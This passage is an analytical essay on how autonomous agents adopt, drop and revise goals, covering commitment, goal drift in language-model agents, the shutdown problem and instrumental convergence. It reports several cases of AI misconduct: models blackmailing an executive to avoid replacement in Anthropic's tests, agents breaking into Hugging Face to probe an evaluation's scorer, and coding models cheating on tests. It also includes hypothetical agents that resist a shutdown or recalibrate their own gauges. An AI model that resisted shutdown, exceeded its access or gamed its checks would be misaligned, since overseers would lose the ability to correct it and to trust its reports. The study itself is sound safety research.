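The second Willie follows the rule for persistent goals exactly. Cohen and Levesque called this commitment fanatical and also defined a weaker kind that is relative to a reason. If Willie's goal is relative to the owner's wanting a beer, Willie can drop the goal when the owner changes their mind. The third Willie shows that, besides following a rule about dropping goals, an agent has to avoid actions that would defeat a goal it still has.

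Fanatical commitment also keeps an agent from switching when something better appears. Suppose a car is on a 25-minute drive to station A when station C opens two minutes away. The car hasn't charged at A yet but still can, so it keeps driving there. Making the goal relative to the battery being low doesn't help, because the battery is still low. If the goal is instead relative to A being the best place to charge, the car will switch to C, but it has to keep comparing A with every other option, so commitment saves it little effort.

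A designer could have the car commit firmly to charging and less firmly to the station it has chosen. The car might look for another station only when its map changes, and switch only if that station saves at least ten minutes. It would then go to C without reconsidering A at every junction.

Leask reports a different objection from Munindar Singh. Cohen and Levesque's definition implies that a competent agent will eventually believe it has achieved its goal. But an agent can try any number of times, fail every time, and still believe that success is possible. A robot with a 1% chance of opening a jammed door on each attempt has no reason to believe the goal is impossible. It should still give up at some point, if only because it has other things to do.

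How committed an agent should be depends on how fast its surroundings change. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in simulations in the early 1990s. According to Leask, agents that immediately gave up impossible intentions mostly did better than agents that never reconsidered, and the most effective agents reconsidered in response to certain changes in the environment. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later tested agents that estimated whether reconsidering was worth the time it took. These agents reconsidered more often in faster-changing environments, without a designer setting the rate for each environment.

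### Revising all the goals together

An agent that drops one goal still has to decide what to do with the others. Grant and colleagues, whose work Leask builds on, define a rational agent by its set of intentions. The agent's beliefs must be consistent, it must be able to carry out each intended action, and its goals must be compatible and not yet achieved. No other set that meets these conditions may have a greater benefit, which is the value of the goals minus the cost of the actions. If several sets are equally good after a change, the agent picks the one closest to what it intended before.

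Because closeness only breaks ties, an agent that followed this definition would replace all its intentions for a tiny gain. The definition also treats each intention as a single action and leaves out how the steps of one plan affect those of another, as when two plans need the same port.

GROVE, Leask's own model, looks at the steps:

1. For each goal, the agent takes its goal-plan tree and derives the sequences of steps that would achieve the goal.
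2. It interleaves sequences for different goals, for example two steps towards one goal, then one towards another.
3. It discards every interleaving that it could not carry out from start to finish.
4. It follows the most preferred of the rest.

When the agent's beliefs or desires change, a different interleaving may become the most preferred, and the agent then revises its intentions. Using interleavings also handles conflicts that the graph of pairs misses. With 10 units of energy and three goals that need 4 each, the agent has enough energy for any two goals, but every interleaving that achieves all three fails at step 3.

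Leask illustrates the need for revision with a Mars rover on a round trip to collect rocks. On the way, it sees another interesting rock. Before it adopts the goal of collecting this rock, it has to consider whether it can reach it and whether there is room on board, and if there isn't, whether to leave another rock behind. The new rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder, so the rover gives up that goal. Later its wheels slip, and one of its rocks falls into the collection bin. The rover should accept that it has achieved the goal of collecting that rock, even though it didn't do so as planned. Another rock falls on the ground. The plan for that rock has failed, but the goal is still possible, so the rover should pick the rock up and try again.

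Leask also holds that an agent should abandon a half-finished goal if an incompatible one is now preferable. Progress still matters, because it reduces the effort needed to finish. Suppose a rover can collect only one of two samples. The first is worth 10 and the second 12, and each takes 6 units of effort, which are subtracted from its worth. At the start, the second is better, with a net value of 6 against 4. If the rover discovers the second sample after putting 4 units of effort into the first, finishing the first takes only 2 more and has a net value of 8, so it should finish. An agent that counts only the remaining effort will therefore often stick to its goals.

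GROVE's main drawback is the number of interleavings. Three goals with five steps each have 756,756, and three with ten steps each have about 5.6 trillion, even if the agent knows only one way to achieve each goal. Leask therefore proposes a bounded version that examines a sample, and states conditions under which it commits to a rational execution. If one interleaving in 100 is good enough and the agent draws 300 at random, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a million is good enough, as may happen when many steps have to occur in a particular order, it will almost certainly find none. Leask proves that GROVE meets the first four of Grant and colleagues' conditions and constrains an agent's behaviour more than Harland and colleagues' life cycle does. These results concern the model's logic and don't show how well a robot would perform with it.

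### Changing plans after an anomaly

A robot in trouble may not have time to compare thousands of interleavings. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2021) tests a quicker rule for choosing what to do after an anomaly, the paper's term for a surprise that prompts a new goal in goal-driven autonomy.

A simulated underwater vehicle has to find spots crowded with tagged fish in a marine sanctuary. It has 600 units of time to survey 25 square cells. A remora, a fish that attaches itself to larger bodies, can halve the vehicle's speed, and a second halves it again. Currents push the vehicle off course, and blockades keep it out of some cells.

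After an anomaly, the agent chooses between a new goal that deals with the anomaly, such as swimming backwards to shake off a remora, and a goal from its existing list, such as surveying another cell. It estimates which existing goals the anomaly affects. If the listed goal is one of them, the agent pursues the new goal, and otherwise it pursues the listed one. Kondrakunta and colleagues compared this agent with two others that each always preferred one kind of goal. The table shows the share of crowded spots each agent found and, in brackets, its F1 score, which also falls if the agent reports spots that aren't crowded.

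| Anomalies | Always picks from the list | Always forms a new goal | Chooses between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoras and currents | 62% (0.760) | 67% (0.766) | 84% (0.908) |
| Remoras, currents and blockades | 54% (0.697) | 65% (0.765) | 79% (0.872) |

Choosing clearly helped, but Kondrakunta and colleagues point out that near the end of a mission the agent may do better to tolerate a remora and survey one more cell. Their procedure has no explicit step for this. Because a remora slows every survey, the agent would normally remove it however little time was left.

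Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022), in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations*, added a third option, changing the current goal to a similar one. The new procedure reduces the situation to a few yes-or-no or high-or-low answers. The agent rates three effects of the anomaly: the threat to its goals, the damage to its "health", and how often the anomaly recurs. It also estimates whether it has the resources to achieve more than 85% of its goals. It then applies these rules in order:

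1. If any effect is high and resources are sufficient, form a new goal to deal with the anomaly.
2. If all effects are low and resources are sufficient, compare the goal it would get by selecting from its list with the one it would get by changing its current goal. Prefer a goal that responds to a crisis to one that preserves the agent or its resources, and prefer that to an ordinary task.
3. If both goals are of the same type, take the one that uses fewer resources.

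Another rule would have the agent delegate its goals to another agent when resources are insufficient. Kondrakunta and colleagues include it only to show how one could extend the procedure, and they didn't test it. Taken literally, the rule could do harm, because a vehicle that was low on power and had a remora attached would hand over its survey but, under these rules, do nothing about the remora.

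They tested the main procedure in 300 trials of the marine survey and 2,000 trials of a tower-building simulation. In the second simulation, an agent builds five to ten towers before a deadline while an arsonist burns towers and a thief steals blocks. They compared the procedure with an agent that ignored anomalies, one that chose among the operations at random, and one that worked in a world without anomalies. In both simulations, the agent that ignored anomalies achieved the smallest share of its goals, and the random agent did somewhat better. The agent using the procedure gradually caught up with the agent that faced no anomalies. This is a good result, but the comparison is easier than the one in 2021 because it includes neither an agent that always forms a new goal after an anomaly nor one that always picks another goal from its list.

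The procedure also relies on experts to set its thresholds, and its description is not entirely consistent. Under the written rule, an agent should treat an anomaly it has never met as a high risk, so a vehicle meeting its first blockade would stop to inspect it. In the worked example, the vehicle instead rates every effect of its first blockade as low and goes to survey another cell. Either response could be reasonable, depending on how much time the vehicle has left and how many more blockades it is likely to meet.

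### Goal drift in language-model agents

The agents described so far keep an explicit list of goals, so a designer can check whether a goal is still there. The goal of a language-model agent is usually text in its instructions, followed by a growing record of what the agent has done. The agent can gradually stop acting on the goal without deciding to drop it, which researchers call goal drift.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then exposed them to pressure towards competing objectives. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in their context as it got longer.

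*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and found them largely robust, even under deliberate pressure. But many of them drifted when given a record in which a weaker agent had already done so. This matters because one agent often takes over a task from another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studied programming agents whose instructions conflicted with other values. The agents were more likely to break an instruction that went against security or privacy than one that favoured them. Some drift may therefore come from values the model learnt in training, and a user might welcome it if the instruction was careless.

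An agent that drifts breaks Cohen and Levesque's rule, because it gives up a goal it has neither achieved nor found impossible. Repeating the goal at intervals might help an agent that has lost track of it in a long record. It may not help an agent that has inherited drift, because that agent already has the original goal in its instructions and follows its predecessor's example instead. A separate program that compares each action with the goal could catch the drift if the goal is precise enough to check.

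## How feasibility limits shape what an agent pursues

Sometimes an agent's limits rule out every goal that would meet a need. Suppose latency on the slow private line has reached 9.5 milliseconds, no other element has idle capacity, the contract doesn't allow a higher priority, and element 4 needs hardware that only an engineer can install. In Sifakis and colleagues' 2025 design, an engineer may then have to intervene. The agent could also wait, lower its standard, or try to make more goals feasible.

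### When no goal is feasible

Handing the problem to an engineer helps only if the engineer can do something the agent can't. Engineers can install hardware, may have the authority to move another customer's traffic, and may know a remedy that isn't in the meta-goal. But if a storm has cut the only cable to an island and no ship can sail, the engineer can't restore the line today either.

A handover also takes time. If latency is rising by 0.1 ms a week, the line will reach its 10 ms limit in five weeks. If arranging an engineer's visit takes three weeks, the agent has to ask for one within two weeks. An agent that asks only after trying everything else may ask too late, so it should treat the handover as a goal with its own deadline.

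Sifakis and colleagues want engineers to stop running the network from day to day and concentrate on strategy, goals and supplying knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a drawback of such plans in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers leave people the tasks they couldn't automate and take away the routine work that kept people in practice. Engineers would get the problems the agent couldn't solve, on a network they rarely operate. The agent can help by reporting each goal it rejected and the limit that ruled it out.

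If nobody can take over in time, the agent needs a safe fallback. In driving automation, engineers call this a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as being parked in a lay-by. Parking doesn't charge the battery, but it keeps the passengers safe while they wait for help. With 1% charge in a long tunnel, the car may no longer be able to reach a lay-by, so staying within reach of a safe stop should be one of its invariant goals.

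Waiting makes sense if the limit is likely to lift before the condition fails. Suppose a message-handling agent must act before its buffer is full. If 10% of the buffer is free and the agent uses another 1% each minute, it has ten minutes. If a handover takes four minutes, the agent can wait up to six for another program to release memory. Waiting is riskier for a car that keeps driving, because every kilometre may put another charger out of range.

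Lowering the standard can be reasonable too. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people look for an option that is good enough, and that they lower their standard when such options are hard to find. Whether an agent should do this depends on what the standard is for. A 15% battery threshold is a safety margin, and 10% may be plenty when a charger is nearby. The 10 ms limit is the customer's requirement. If the agent changed it to 11 ms, the need would disappear but the customer would still have a slow line. The agent could instead ask the customer to accept 11 ms for a month.

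Finally, the agent could try to make more goals feasible, for example by asking the manager of a bus depot for permission to charge there. This is often the best response, but it is hard to know where the agent should stop. Staying switched on or gaining more energy, computing power, money or authority would make more goals feasible for almost any need.

### From needs to self-preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because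 these would help it play chess, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Applied to Sifakis's scheme, the argument would run as follows:

1. The agent must keep its operating conditions true.
2. Continued running and more resources help it meet almost any need.
3. It chooses goals by their value.
4. It will therefore tend to choose goals that keep it running and bring it more resources.

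Omohundro derives self-protection from the goal of playing chess, whereas designers in Sifakis's scheme build it in directly by including energy and an intact body among an agent's survival conditions. An agent can therefore resist being switched off without sophisticated reasoning. Suppose an engineer schedules a shutdown for midnight, and the agent has the condition "power will be available for the next 12 hours". At noon the condition becomes false, which creates a need. The meta-goal might include switching to the backup battery and asking the engineer to postpone. Both may be feasible and permitted, so the agent could resist the shutdown while doing exactly what it was designed to do.

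A designer could make the condition stop applying once an authorised person has ordered a shutdown. This fits the spirit of Sifakis's scheme, where operating conditions serve the agent's mission, because a shutdown suspends or ends that mission. But if a shutdown cancels every need, an agent with several failing conditions could deal with them all by getting someone to switch it off.

Philosophers and computer scientists call this difficulty the shutdown problem. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause that instruction, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley considers it more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but thinks decision theorists should work on it too, because powerful artificial agents are coming and people need to be able to turn them off.

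### Do more resources always help?

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) supports the second premise by noting that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better outcomes. Some of an agent's needs are exceptions. An agent that needs a software update may have to restart to install it, so continuing to run would prevent the update. A delivery robot that has lost the trust of other robots won't regain it by occupying all the chargers.

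Many needs also have a ceiling. Sifakis's car charges to 80% and stops, whereas the chess robot can always win another game. But a car that tries to make sure it will always have enough charge has no ceiling. Suppose keeping a condition true is worth 100 to an agent, and each backup battery has an independent 10% chance of failing. The probability that the condition holds is 90% with one battery, 99% with two, and 99.9% with three. If a battery costs 1, the second is worth buying because it adds 9, but the third isn't because it adds only 0.9. If the agent can take batteries from others and gives no weight to their loss, it always gains a little by taking one more. Whether the agent stops therefore depends on which losses its value system counts.

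In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) makes a more general objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different ends will pursue many of the same means, including survival, resources and keeping their present desires. Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, it would be irrational for an agent that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible to spend time gathering resources first.

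According to Gallow, the objection that a superintelligent agent could get resources at little cost already assumes something about the agent's desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want.

To find out whether any means are favoured regardless of an agent's ends, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random value to each possible outcome. The values are independent of each other, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. In a single decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer any act A to any act B as B to A, even if A gathers resources and B doesn't.

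Some biases do appear when Sia has three or more options or makes a series of choices. She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages tend to fall near the middle. If the values follow the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its outcomes. An act with one certain outcome gives 1, while an act with four equally likely outcomes gives 0.5. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

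Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them so that she is guaranteed to choose a. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes, so if the values of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. For the same reason, she prefers to keep her options open. If she can take one of five prizes now or wait and choose from the other four, she waits 80% of the time.

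But keeping options open can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so she is more likely to play. Two opposing biases also affect whether she seeks power. She is more likely to do so because there are more plans for seeking power, but less likely because those plans leave more to chance. Gallow doesn't know which bias is stronger.

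*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. One could reply that the agent decides while it still has the goal and can foresee that giving it up will make success less likely. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making it more probable, and examines whether existing accounts can support his alarming conclusion.

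Gallow's results count against the claim that these drives will appear whatever an agent wants. We can infer much less from them about a network agent, because its designers didn't choose its needs at random. If one of those needs is to always have power, the agent has a reason to preserve itself, even though Sia may not.

### How far an agent can look for a solution

The third premise, that the agent chooses by value, leads to self-preservation only if the agent's options include ways to preserve itself. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined. The program searches through chess moves, so more computing power would help it find better moves but couldn't make it look for ways to stay switched on.

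This is true of an ordinary chess program, but Omohundro has in mind a robot that can act in the world and reason about the results. An agent built on Sifakis's scheme could be like either. If engineers have stored every goal it may consider, and none involves preventing a shutdown, it can't choose to prevent one. If a language model generates its possible goals and the agent has general-purpose tools, it may consider almost anything a person could do with a computer.

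An agent might try to remove the feasibility limits that are meant to rule out bad options. Omohundro predicts that a system with a reason to modify itself will treat any barrier against doing so as a problem to solve. Designers want agents to work around some limits. For example, if a charger's plug doesn't fit a car, it makes sense for the car to look for an adapter. But if the charger is reserved for buses, the car may ask for permission and shouldn't grant it to itself. Designers should therefore specify which limits an agent may work to remove and which only people may change, and they should make sure the filter on goals also covers goals that would change the filter.

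### Needs that developers did not define

Sifakis observes that people sometimes knowingly break ethical rules because of biological needs, whereas developers will define the "needs" of AI agents. This point could serve as a reply to Omohundro, though Sifakis doesn't present it as one. If an agent has only the needs its developers gave it, the developers can leave out any need to survive or acquire things.

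Even if developers define all the needs, they can define them badly, as with the agent that resists a midnight shutdown. Omohundro's argument also doesn't require a need to survive, since a chess robot might protect itself to keep playing chess. The reply also holds only if developers write the needs down. They can do that in Sifakis's architecture, but a language model acquires its dispositions in training, and its developers may discover some of them only by testing it.

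When an agent does something harmful, the fault may lie in its needs, its limits, or both. An agent with faulty needs pursues something it shouldn't want at all, so its conditions or training should change. If its limits are at fault, it pursues something reasonable by means it should have ruled out, and it needs better filters or outside controls.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving them harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email. In some versions, the model learnt that the company was going to replace it, that the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal, or both. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company, for example by blackmailing an executive. In a test with both a conflict and a planned replacement, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. In versions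 with neither, the models almost never misbehaved.

In one version, the replacement would have the same goal as the current model. The model should then have little reason to resist, according to Omohundro's argument, because its successor would carry on the work. Models often resisted anyway. Nobody had told them to keep themselves running, so they had probably picked up something like a need for self-preservation in training, perhaps from the many stories in which people or machines fight for survival. This is evidence against Sifakis's reply, at least for language models. The blackmail also reveals a fault in the models' limits, since even an agent with a legitimate need to keep running shouldn't use blackmail to meet it.

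These scenarios were artificial and left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and Anthropic reported no such cases from real use. However, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. The models are more than a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

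In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

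Sifakis's reply is about needs, so even if it were right, it would offer little protection against faults in an agent's limits. An agent with ordinary needs may be especially likely to exceed its limits when it can't find a legitimate way to succeed. For example, the coding models tested by Zhong and colleagues cheated on tests they couldn't honestly pass. So it is important to let an agent report that no goal is feasible without penalising it.

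### When easy goals displace important ones

Limits can also make an agent attempt too little. For the slow private line, new hardware would reduce latency the most, but the agent prefers a new route because it can set one up without help. Doing this once is sensible. But suppose the network has three spare routes, and each keeps latency within the limit for four months before becoming crowded. The agent reroutes the line now, in month 4 and in month 8. In month 12 it has no routes left and asks for new hardware, which takes six months to arrive, so the line is too slow from month 12 to month 18.

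The agent could have avoided this by asking for the hardware at any time in the first six months. But each new route ended the need, so the agent had no reason to consider hardware again until latency rose. The agent also treats the goals as alternatives, although the best response was to set up a new route and order the hardware as well. A designer could have the agent count how often each need returns. If a need returns a second time, the agent could look for a goal that deals with the cause, even if that goal requires help or takes longer.

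Judging an agent by its success rate can strengthen its preference for easy goals. Suppose an agent has nine easy goals worth 1 each, which it always achieves, and one hard goal worth 50, which it achieves 40% of the time. If it attempts only the easy goals, its success rate is 100% and it produces a value of 9. If it also attempts the hard one, its expected success rate falls to 94%, but the expected value rises to 29. An operator who rewards the success rate will get an agent that avoids the most valuable goal.

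Sometimes an agent's easiest goal is to change the measurement. Omohundro describes a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins in an internal register. If it values a high count, it can increase the number without playing. In the same way, a car could stop registering a need for charge by recalibrating its battery gauge. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. This helps, but the car still learns about its battery only through measurements. A second gauge that the car can't adjust would be a useful check.

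### Adaptive preferences

People, too, may stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. The book's title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster thought this process works unconsciously, by reducing the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He distinguished it from deliberate character planning, as when someone who will never be rich tries to value a simple life.

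Elster criticised the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If people want little because they have never had the chance to have more, a society could satisfy them fully and still treat them badly.

He also distinguished adaptation from learning. Suppose someone moves from the city to the country and comes to prefer living there. If the preference disappears as soon as they can live in the city again, they were probably just resigned to the country. If it lasts, they may have learnt from experience what country life is like.

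Something similar can happen even if an agent feels no discomfort. Suppose a network agent adjusts its latency limits to match what it has achieved. After a year without spare capacity, it has raised the limit for the private line from 10 ms to 12 ms. It reports no unmet needs, although the service is worse. Its values, its list of possible goals or its estimates of success could adapt in the same way. Gaven and colleagues' agent, for instance, seldom practised goals it expected to fail at, so it could go on underestimating its chances.

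Elster's test is useful here, but an engineer should hope for the opposite result. If spare capacity returns and the agent restores the 10 ms limit, the lower standard was only temporary. If the limit stays at 12 ms, the shortage is still affecting the service even though capacity has returned. As a simple precaution, engineers can store the original limit alongside the temporary one and give the temporary one an expiry date. They can then see that someone has lowered the standard, and for how long.

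An agent that never let anyone change its operating conditions would keep the 10 ms limit, but it would also resist an engineer trying to correct a condition that was wrong from the start. The agent should therefore be unable to lower its own standards but should accept changes from people with the authority to make them.

Elster's critics point out that adaptation is often harmless or even good. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum notes that children who want to fly like birds eventually give up the wish and are probably better off. In her view, judging whether a preference is a problem requires an account of what people should be able to do and be, as well as knowledge of how the preference arose. For a network, the equivalent would be a minimum standard of service that doesn't depend on the network's recent performance.

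Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), proposes instead that an adaptive preference is worth acting on if the person endorses it on reflection. Serene Khader, who writes about women's lives under deprivation, warns against assuming that people have adapted their preferences just because they accept bad conditions. They may still want more and be making the best of the options they have. Similarly, the agent that keeps choosing new routes may value new hardware as highly as ever but consider it infeasible. An engineer can check by inspecting the agent's value system, or by making the hardware available and seeing what the agent chooses.

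Bruckner's test is harder to apply to an agent because the latency limit belongs to the customer, who would have to endorse the change to 12 ms knowing that 10 ms may become possible again. But a customer who has had a slow line for a year may also have got used to it, so the operator should compare the customer's answer with what the customer asked for before the line slowed down.
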